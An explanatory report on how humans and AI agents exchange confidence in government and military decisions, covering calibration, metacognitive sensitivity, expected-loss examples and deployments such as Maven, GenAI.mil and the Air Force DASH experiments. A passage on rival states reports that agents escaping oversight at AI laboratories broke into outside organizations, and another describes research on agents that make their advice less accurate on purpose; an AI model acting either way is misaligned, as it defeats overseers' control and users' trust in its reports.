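# Confidence signals in human-AI teams for government and military decisions

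## Human-AI teams and the confidence they exchange

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. In government and military decisions, officials, analysts and commanders now work in such teams with software that searches, analyses and recommends. They must decide in each case how far to rely on the software, and they base this largely on how confident it appears. Research on these confidence signals draws on the psychology of metacognition (monitoring and judging one's own knowledge and performance) and on computer science, which has its own measures of how well a model's probabilities match its results.

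In a hypothetical case, a sanctions office has to decide by evening whether to send a boarding party to a cargo ship. An AI agent has checked port records, ownership filings and the ship's position reports, and concludes that the ship is carrying prohibited cargo. An analyst who knows the trade route and has looked at satellite pictures of the loading thinks it isn't. She should keep to her own view if the agent's verdict rests on a single gap in the position reports and is little better than a coin toss, but she should probably defer to the agent if its verdicts of this sort are right nineteen times in twenty. She cannot look inside the agent to find out how reliable its verdict is, so she has to rely on a sentence on a screen, perhaps with a percentage. The agent likewise has only what she typed about her own doubts.

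The agent here is a bespoke agent, an AI system built or configured for one office's task that can search, analyse and recommend in several steps. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) have already collected baseline results on a simulated version of a comparable task, before adding an AI system to it.

### What makes it a team

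*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military research needs by a committee of the US National Academies, takes its definition of a human-AI team from Cuevas and colleagues (2007). The committee considers an AI system part of the team only if its work and the people's work depend on each other and it operates with some autonomy. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are still tools. The agent in the ship case arguably qualifies as a team member because it selects which records to search, and because its verdict should affect what the analyst concludes and vice versa.

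Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the word "team". He argues that it raises expectations designers cannot meet, and he prefers names such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the person stays in control. The National Academies committee agreed that the argument has merit but kept the word, because team members need not be human (armed forces have long worked with animals) or equal in authority. It also noted general agreement that the human should be in charge. The dispute has limited bearing on confidence signals, because a person who regards the agent as a tool still needs to know when its output is wrong. Shneiderman's concern is still relevant, however, because someone who thinks of the agent as a colleague may interpret its manner as she would a colleague's and draw the wrong conclusion.

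The committee also judged that a person and an AI system together will do better than either alone only if people can (1) understand and predict what the system does, (2) trust it appropriately, (3) make accurate decisions from its input, and (4) control it in time. Researchers call it complementarity when a team performs better than its better member would alone. The second and third conditions depend on whether the analyst can tell a strong verdict from a weak one.

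### How each side shows how sure it is

A confidence estimate is the probability that a person or machine internally assigns to its own judgment being correct. Expressed confidence is what the other team member sees or hears of that estimate. For example, the agent may compute a probability of 0.7 that its verdict is right but report only "The vessel is carrying prohibited cargo", which leaves out the probability entirely.

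Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a review of what psychologists and computer scientists know about both, draw a further line between confidence and uncertainty. Uncertainty is the wider internal picture of what might be the case, e.g., some probability on weapons, some on embargoed oil and some on ordinary grain. Confidence attaches to one choice, here the verdict "prohibited". (Steyvers and Peters reserve the word for the overt evaluation, which is narrower than the usage adopted here.)

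People use such estimates to guide their own actions as well as to inform others. *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* gives the example of someone who feels ill, doubts she can diagnose herself and therefore goes to a doctor. Here the doubt is the evaluation, and the visit is the control that follows from it. An analyst does the same when she doubts her reading of a satellite image and calls a colleague.

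People signal confidence to each other in several ways. They can give a rating ("about 70%") or say "I'm sure" or "I'm not so sure". *Knowing Ourselves Together* treats such reports as a product of explicit metacognition, the slow, deliberate kind that people can put into words. Explanations also convey confidence, since a colleague who can name three independent reasons sounds more likely to be right than one who has a hunch, and often is. People also signal confidence unintentionally through tone of voice, gestures and hesitation. Listeners may be good at reading these signals. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) raises the possibility that we read other people's confidence more accurately than our own.

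An agent that communicates in text lacks most of these ways to convey confidence, and the cues that remain can mislead. People judge a colleague's confidence partly by how long the answer takes, but an agent's pause may only reflect a slow server. The length of the answer is a worse cue. Steyvers and Peters report that users tend to take a longer answer from a language model as a more confident one, even when the model's internal confidence has not changed. Plain expressions of doubt would help, but language models rarely produce them, probably because developers train the models towards answers that people prefer, and people often prefer answers that sound sure. The same kind of training made the answer probabilities of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, less well calibrated, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

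An agent's internal confidence estimate is often more accurate than the confidence it expresses. Researchers can infer the internal estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. They can also ask the model for a percentage. These methods measure different things, and studies have consistently found that word probabilities track correctness more closely than stated percentages do. An office that reads only the agent's prose may therefore miss information about how likely its answers are to be correct.

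The agent also has to take account of the analyst's confidence. When she types that the cargo is "probably legal", the agent should give that remark more weight if she is sure than if she is guessing. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) treats this as a separate skill and leaves testing it to future experiments, in which a language model will receive a recommendation with a confidence score. Language models may struggle with this because, according to the review by Steyvers and Peters, they are worse than people at separating a speaker's belief from their own when they interpret an uncertain statement.

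### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

A confidence signal can be good in two ways, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity, and an agent can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that prove correct. If an agent is well calibrated, three quarters of the judgments it makes with 75% confidence should be right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its correct judgments from its wrong ones.

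Suppose two agents each judge 100 ships, and each gets 80 right. Agent A reports 80% confidence every time. Agent B reports 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Confidence when correct | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 97.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.188 |
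| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.5 | 1 |

Computer scientists usually summarize miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group verdicts by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Agent B's 80 verdicts at 99% were all correct, a gap of 0.01, and its 20 verdicts at 90% were all wrong, a gap of 0.90. Its error is therefore 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. The AUC, which measures sensitivity, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Agent A produces only ties, so its AUC is 0.5.

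Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Agent B is badly overconfident, although it is always more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones. A single overall score can hide this difference. The Brier score, a common choice, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). It is 0.160 for Agent A and 0.162 for Agent B, so a buyer who compared the agents on accuracy and Brier score would find them almost identical.

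The analyst would find a large difference. Suppose the office sets a deferral threshold, a confidence level below which the agent must pass a case to a person, at 95%. Agent B then passes exactly the 20 ships it got wrong to a person. Agent A passes all 100, or none if the threshold is under 80%. Agent B's fault is also easier to repair, because anyone with a record of its past results can relabel its two numbers to match how often it is right. Relabelling can't help Agent A, which gives every ship the same number. Until someone relabels Agent B's numbers, however, it is the more dangerous of the two for a newcomer, who will read 90% as nearly certain. A research talk at UC Irvine (2025) identified conditions under which a less accurate AI system with higher sensitivity leads people to better decisions.

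Real systems fall between the two extremes. Steyvers and Peters report an AUC of 0.778 and a calibration error of 0.115 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. After training to state its confidence in words, GPT-4.1 mini had an AUC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.07 on short trivia questions. The tasks and the methods of reading confidence differ, so the gap between the models doesn't cleanly measure progress, and newer models have overtaken both. If ties are rare, an AUC of 0.778 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct one about two times in nine.

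Most measures of sensitivity, including the AUC, tend to rise when the judge gets better at the task, so an apparent gain in self-knowledge may be a gain in skill. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a measure called meta-d′ by d′, the standard measure of skill at telling two kinds of case apart. Both calibration and sensitivity also vary across tasks and domains. Agent A's 80% holds for ships like those in its record. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was built and tested on, can break the match between confidence and accuracy without any visible change in the agent's output.

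### How people compare with language models

The analyst's confidence, like the model's, is imperfect in both calibration and sensitivity. Steyvers and Peters find that people and language models both tend to be overconfident on the same task. They also find that the two can have similar sensitivity, although the study behind that comparison did not correct for differences in accuracy. Recent models can translate words such as "likely" into numbers reasonably close to what people on average understand by them. One theory holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another, which is similar to the method of asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers.

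The differences between people and language models matter more for anyone setting up a team. Many researchers think that people form confidence through a second, separate evaluation of their first judgment. A language model may not do this unless its design or instructions call for it. Feedback can reduce a person's overconfidence, but there is no evidence that it improves her sensitivity. Developers can train a model to improve in both respects, but the gain carries over only partly to other subjects. Learning to put a number on its confidence in a single answer also does not make a model better at picking which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. An office therefore cannot assume that an agent's confidence will be reliable on one kind of case because it was reliable on another.

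### Relying too much and too little

Misreading a machine's confidence leads to two opposite errors. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led one to reject it. The analyst makes this error if her satellite pictures plainly show grain going into the hold and she sends the boarding party anyway because the screen shows 90%. Under-reliance is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. She makes this error if the agent has a far better record than hers on this kind of ship and she overrules it on a hunch. The outcome alone does not establish either error, because someone who follows an agent with a good record, and has no evidence against its advice, can still turn out to be wrong through bad luck.

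The confidence of both the person and the machine contributes to these errors. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which an AI system's high confidence ratings raised users' trust even when its information was inaccurate. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) describes people's underconfidence as a known driver of automation bias and reports that handing mental work to an AI system impairs users' calibration of their own confidence. Agent B could plausibly lead the same analyst into both errors in turn. She might believe its 90% ratings until it has misled her a few times, then discount its 99% ratings as well.

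### Benjamin's claim about aligned expression

If each member's confidence can be off in its own way, improving the agent alone may not be enough. Aaron Benjamin, a psychologist who directs the Human Memory and Cognition Laboratory at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argues that human-AI teams are likely to reach their full decision-making capacity only when members have "aligned means of expressing and coordinating metacognitive states". He made this argument in *Metacognitive Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, which lists it under 29 April 2026.

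Aligned expression here means that the same stated confidence corresponds to the same chance of being right, whichever team member states it. Official vocabularies that tie words like "likely" to ranges of probability aim for this among human analysts. To see why it might matter, suppose the team always adopts the verdict of its more confident member, and a well-calibrated analyst reports 85% confidence in her verdict on the ship. If she is paired with Agent A, which reports 80%, the team adopts her verdict, as it should. If she is paired with Agent B on one of its bad days, it reports 90% and the team adopts its verdict, which is certain to be wrong. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025) applied a similar rule with 100 participants who judged the control delays of a simulated robot. Joint accuracy depended on the AI system's calibration, and pairing people with a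 poorly calibrated system made performance worse.

Only an abstract of Benjamin's seminar is public. It describes three projects and a "bonus" but gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. In the first project, his laboratory studied human teams on general-knowledge and estimation problems to find which parts of their metacognitive exchange make it succeed. The second develops algorithms that draw confidence assessments from neural networks, aiming to match human calibration. In the third, people worked on an estimation task with an agent, and those whose agent supplied confidence assessments outperformed the others. The bonus concerns agents that accommodate people's metacognitive illusions and improve teamwork by making their own advice less accurate.

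The abstract cites no publications. The closest published counterpart to the first project is Unal's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Two heads are better than one*, which Benjamin supervised. Unal had participants answer general-knowledge questions either alone or in pairs that could talk, then combined the solo answers using various pooling rules. In three experiments, the pairs that talked did better than every pooled version. A fourth experiment, on spotting misinformation, had more complicated results. The dissertation supports the view that interaction adds something beyond the sum of what people know. It supports a claim about confidence less strongly, because people who talk also exchange facts and reasons, and every team member was human.

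The closest evidence for the third project comes from other groups. It includes the robot study and a behavioural experiment, reported in the UC Irvine talk, in which greater sensitivity in the AI system improved people's decisions. A forerunner of the bonus appears in *Uncalibrated models can improve human-AI collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), which *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites.

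None of this yet establishes the claim. Benjamin's third project compares an agent that supplies confidence ratings with one that does not, and a team could benefit from the ratings even if its members used the scale differently. A direct test would hold the agent's accuracy and sensitivity fixed and vary only whether its 80% means the same as the analyst's. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how well calibrated people are. Benjamin calls superior calibration the hallmark of human confidence ratings in most circumstances, whereas Steyvers and Peters stress how often people appear overconfident, and add that this may sometimes be a sensible strategy given the consequences of different mistakes. If Steyvers and Peters are closer to the truth, aligning the agent's confidence with the analyst's could make the agent overconfident too.

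## Where these teams are used in government and the military, and why

Governments began using human-AI teams before researchers had established how team members should communicate their confidence to each other. The most complete public record covers the US military, and most of its figures come from officials who run or promote the systems. Civil departments have published less about how well their teams perform, although auditors in several countries have counted the software these departments use. The table shows the situation at the end of 2026, except for the two British entries, which describe records from 2024.

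| System | What the software does | What the person does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (US) | Drafts, searches and summarizes documents; runs agents that staff build | Sets the task and uses or rejects the result | Fielded |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Combines intelligence feeds, flags objects, proposes and ranks options | Approves targets and gives orders | Fielded, used in combat |
| Agent Network (US) | Scans intelligence and operational systems and presents options | Makes every targeting decision | Launched June 2026, in development |
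| Army Cyber Command's agents (US) | Do analysts' and engineers' work on networks | Checks the work and retrains the agents | Limited use on a live network |
| DASH and MASH tools (US, with allies) | Propose weapons and plans | Judges the proposals and chooses | Experiments only |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (US) | Would run unmanned systems | Not settled | Proposed |
| Immigration case tool (UK) | Recommends cases for action | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | Fielded |
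| Benefit advances model (UK) | Flags possible fraud | Decides the claim | Fielded |

### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a portal that gives US service members, civilian defence staff and contractors access to commercial language models. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Claude is not on the portal because Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for any lawful purpose.

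Officials disagree about how many people use GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from a senior official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That weekly figure exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, so either the officials counted differently or one of them was wrong, and Mazol's lower figure is safer to use.

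Much of the work is administrative. The department says its version of ChatGPT helps with document-heavy planning, policy and logistics, and staff can set it up for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked the portal for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted it could do much more.

Some of the agents on it do have more serious tasks. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that agents there search federal law and give guidance on the law of armed conflict (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). An officer who can judge whether a memo reads well may be unable to tell whether a legal answer is right, and then she depends on how sure the agent appears. Stanley counted more than 60,000 deployed agents, whereas another official had said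 a few weeks earlier that staff had created 100,000. Staff may well have built many agents they never used. Stanley also reported more than 1.2 million users and training for more than 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users. The department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks as well.

### Maven and Agent Network

The US government owns the Maven Smart System, and Palantir develops it. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when intelligence analysts could spend sixteen hours a day watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Engineers trained vision models to alert the analysts when something of interest appeared. According to Stanley, the alerts worked but did not help enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens. The engineers then joined the units, studied how they made decisions, and built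 the tools around those decisions.

The present system combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists AI tools in the system that identify and track objects and people, and others that create, test and rank courses of action. RUSI adds that no algorithm takes in raw data and delivers an approved target, because people work between the steps. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, describes reports that the military used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them and assess whether striking them was legal. These are separate judgments, and an agent could be very reliable on a target's location but much less so on its legal status, so one confidence figure for the whole recommendation would be of little use to the commander.

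Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, had begun. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes those numbers to Mazol and also reports Stanley's statement that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials credit Maven with over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). These numbers show that US forces used the system heavily, but not how many strikes began with a software recommendation or how often such recommendations were wrong.

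Use of Maven is still spreading. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, which is a permanent program with its own budget line, by the end of September. The Marine Corps counted some 5,500 Marine users in a single month that summer, and opened Maven to all its commands under an agreement of 1 October.

Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, uses custom agents built inside Maven. During the Iran campaign, engineers sat on its operations floor and built about 33 tools in two weeks, aiming for a first version of each within 24 hours. One tool summarized diplomatic cables that might affect basing or overflight. Another summarized the past day for the commander in about 15 seconds, which had previously taken four to five hours of staff time. About half the tools remain in use. All of this comes from one official, and The Vanguard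 USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no independent confirmation. Even if the savings are real, a new tool has no record of right and wrong answers, so nobody can yet know how reliable its confidence signals are.

Agent Network, which the Department of War launched on 25 June 2026, would expand the use of AI agents in targeting. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use what they find to give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, and commanders make every decision. MeriTalk reported that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting. The named contractors are Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department promised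 testing throughout development and fielding but gave no test results at the launch.

Even when the commander makes the decision, she depends on the agents for the options she chooses from. If they missed a better option, she could not tell from the confidence figures beside the ones they presented.

### Army cyber agents and the planned drone command

Army Cyber Command uses AI agents on a live network, under closer supervision than most. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with agents for a few jobs such as data engineering, and by October it had planned a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. The agents ran in an isolated test environment before their supervisors let them into the Army's part of the defence network (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said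 that none of the agents had strayed yet.

People check the agents' work every day and retrain the agents when necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank said that a human was still in the loop for all of this work, but that the command was deciding, task by task, what to let the agents do alone. A related effort, Project Griffin, seeks agents that respond to attacks so that an operator does not have to act immediately. The Army was due to award two contracts for the project in mid-October and had not decided which responses to allow.

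Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said an existing monitoring platform already detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. If that means the platform catches nine attacks in ten, an operator still doesn't know how likely an alert is to be real. Suppose one event in 1,000 is an attack and the platform also wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts would be real. An agent needs the actual percentage of real alerts to respond to them by itself, and a person needs it to decide whether to let the agent do so.

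The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is at a much earlier stage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Such a command requires authorization from Congress, but according to an internal memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones concern a commander, careers in robotics and purchasing powers, while the division of decisions between operators and software remains open.

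### Benefits, immigration, tax and policing

Civil departments use models that score or rank cases more often than agents that search and reason in several steps. The official's problem is much the same, because she has to decide how much weight to give a flag or score relative to what she knows about the case.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 agencies in a 2025 report, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*. The listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Each use counts once, whether it is a chatbot for drafting emails or a model that affects someone's liberty. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory includes a model of the latter kind, the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to estimate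 how likely a person under supervision outside detention is to abscond. Officers consider the score when they decide how closely to supervise that person. The Government Accountability Office also reported in 2024 that the Internal Revenue Service was using AI models to help select tax returns for audits it uses to study compliance.

In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A staff member then reviews the claim and decides.

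The Home Office's tool for immigration enforcement, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which cases officials should act on. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one without explanation. This makes accepting easier than rejecting, however confident the tool is, so a high acceptance rate would be poor evidence that officials found the recommendations convincing.

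*Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a wider count by the Netherlands Court of Audit, found 433 AI systems in use or under trial across 70 organizations. Only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms, and the organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. The court's 2022 audit of nine government algorithms found that six did not meet its basic requirements. One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when offences such as burglary are likely, so that commanders can direct patrols.

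One advantage civil offices have over military ones is that they learn the outcome of many cases within months. Tax audits, for example, show which returns were wrong, but only among those somebody chose to audit. An office that inspects only the cases its model flags will learn how often the flags are right and almost nothing about the cases the model passed.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

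The most detailed public comparison of people and AI on a military decision comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which the US Air Force ran three times in Las Vegas in 2025. In each round, which lasted about two weeks, software developers built tools for a single step of battle planning, working beside the military crews who would use them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first round, held in April.

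DASH 2, held in July, tested software for choosing the best available weapon system for a given target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without assistance and then built their tools. The organizers then compared crews with and without the software on speed, number of options and quality. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did, with similar accuracy.

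Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded, saying that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people wrote three in 16 minutes, a rate 400 times higher, but that not all the machine's plans would have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the errors were subtle rather than blatant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a tool that proposed infrared-guided weapons without taking the weather into account. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, has elsewhere put the gain in speed at 16-fold. The officers were presumably measuring different things, and neither figure is very informative unless we know how it was calculated.

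DASH 3, held in September with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, asked for complete courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft. According to the Air Force's own release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), machine recommendations came up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) applies the 97% viability figure to the AI systems in general, although it comes from only one of several tools. Some other accounts swap the figures, giving the AI about 90% viable plans produced 97% faster. The release does not give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or how the judges decided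 what was viable.

Ohlund gave most of the caveats himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the best tool had standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The organizers deliberately put the human participants under stress, gave them an hour, and set problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing beforehand, but the people, unlike the software, forgot some of it under pressure. So 48% is a poor estimate of how experienced planners perform on familiar work. Ohlund also said that none of the six company tools was ready for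 operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The main figures are also of limited use to anyone setting up a team, because they compare plans generated by the software with plans generated by people. They can't show whether a person and the software together would do better than the software alone, which is the question of complementarity. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, but the published figures don't show whether crews improved those drafts or made them worse. They also include no confidence ratings from the tools or the crews.

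A follow-up in May 2026, MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), combined three planning steps. The tools identified possible actions against a target, matched weapons to those actions and built the surrounding plan. Each simulation combined software from different companies, and four allied nations observed. An Air Force captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, as Henley reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Ohlund described the first trends to DefenseScoop before the data analysis was finished (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

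Plans with more steps have more chances for error. If each of the 13 steps were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all 13 would be right only about 67% of the time. Errors in real planning are probably not independent, and people may catch some of them. Even so, a commander who sees 97% beside the last step could easily mistake it for the reliability of the whole plan.

### The reasons governments give

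Officials mostly justify these systems by the volume of data, and good evidence supports this reason. According to Terrill, officials report that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people eight hours a day. Nobody could staff such an office, so without software most of the material would go unread. The volume is not evidence that the software picks out the right pages, however. Civil departments can make a similar case for using models to choose which claims or tax returns to inspect, since they cannot inspect them all.

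The evidence that these teams are faster is strong for single steps and weaker for whole decisions. In DASH, software repeatedly produced options faster than crews did. Stanley goes further in his testimony, crediting Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines from days to seconds. Elsewhere in the testimony, he says the time needed to synchronize targeting around Iran fell from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different stages of the work, and both come from the office responsible for the systems.

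The argument that the United States needs these teams to keep pace with rivals rests mainly on assertion. Pugh argues that adversaries will use the technology whatever rules the United States adopts, and Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer told an audience that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Retired Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. He may be right, but their aims don't show what their systems can do. The argument is stronger for cyber defence, because agents that escaped oversight at AI laboratories have already broken into outside organizations. Those incidents show that machine-run attacks are possible, though the agents belonged to American companies, not a rival state.

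The evidence suggests that agents can save labour, which is a good enough reason to use them, but it doesn't establish that the offices using them were short of staff. Stanley says that in Iraq and Afghanistan a larger operation meant more analysts, and Eubank wants agents to take over routine tasks. Transportation Command's 15-second summary would free several hours of staff time a day if that figure holds.

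The evidence is most mixed for the claim that AI gives commanders better options. In DASH 2 the software was about as accurate as people, and some of its plans would have failed. In DASH 3 the best tool did much better than people working under unfavourable conditions. More options are also not necessarily better, particularly if a person has to read them all.

### Checking as the new bottleneck

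Sceptics reply that speeding up one step moves the delay to the next, where a person has to check the result. Claude acknowledged after DASH 2 that people would have to confirm that plans were viable "for the foreseeable future". In that experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20. Ten seconds is also too short to notice that a sensor doesn't suit the weather.

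The tools rank their recommendations, so she would read only the first few of the 300. The ranking would then largely determine her choice, and it helps only if the tool's confidence separates workable plans from unworkable ones. With high metacognitive sensitivity, she could spend her time on the doubtful cases. Otherwise, she must either check every plan and lose the speed, or check only a few and accept the errors. The captain's account of MASH suggests that a crew can keep much of the gain in speed, since his team completed five or six taskings in the time of one, although he did not say how many of the plans were sound.

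The number of agents creates the same difficulty. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, an AI company founder who is enthusiastic about agents, warned in the same article that agents can't detect when they are going wrong unless people implement them carefully. He thought the danger was a confident agent without supervision rather than a stupid one.

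Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues on theoretical grounds that a language model must sometimes fail on tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow, because it performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. This objection is weaker for agents that can pass calculations to ordinary software, but it supports the idea that an agent may answer a hard question as fluently as an easy one.

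Policy also adds to the work of checking confidence signals. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, and it created a board that can waive some testing requirements, according to War on the Rocks. An office that has spent months learning how often its agent is right when it reports 90% confidence could have the model replaced while the interface stays the same, and would then have to measure the new model's accuracy from scratch.

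## What a wrong confidence signal costs

A wrong confidence signal does harm when it changes what the team does, and the amount of harm depends on how serious each possible mistake is. Suppose the sanctions office in the ship example assigns a loss of 4 to boarding an innocent ship, 1 to letting a guilty one pass, and 0 to a correct decision. If *p* is the probability that the ship is carrying prohibited cargo, boarding has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − *p*), and letting the ship pass has an expected loss of *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, so boarding has the lower expected loss only when *p* is above that.

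Suppose the analyst follows the agent's figure. If the agent reports 90% and the true probability is 70%, the team boards the ship, with an expected loss of 1.2 instead of the 0.7 from letting it pass. If the agent reports 70% and the true probability is 90%, the team lets the ship pass, with an expected loss of 0.9 instead of the 0.4 from boarding. In these examples, overstatement and understatement each add 0.5 units of expected loss per ship, or 50 units over 100 such ships.

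| Agent reports | True probability | Team's action | Expected loss | Loss from the better action | Cost of the wrong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | Boards | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 90% | Lets the ship pass | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 85% | Boards | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | Boards | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 99% | Lets the ship pass | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The first two errors cause the same loss only because 70% and 90% are equally far from 80%. When the agent reports 99% and the true probability is 85%, the error causes no loss, because the team would have boarded anyway. When a signal puts the team on the wrong side of 80%, the loss is five times the distance between the true probability and 80%. The loss can therefore reach 4 for an overstatement but only 1 for an understatement, so this office should worry more about an agent that overstates the probability. An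 office for which a missed case is the worse mistake, such as one that screens luggage for explosives, should worry more about an agent that understates it.

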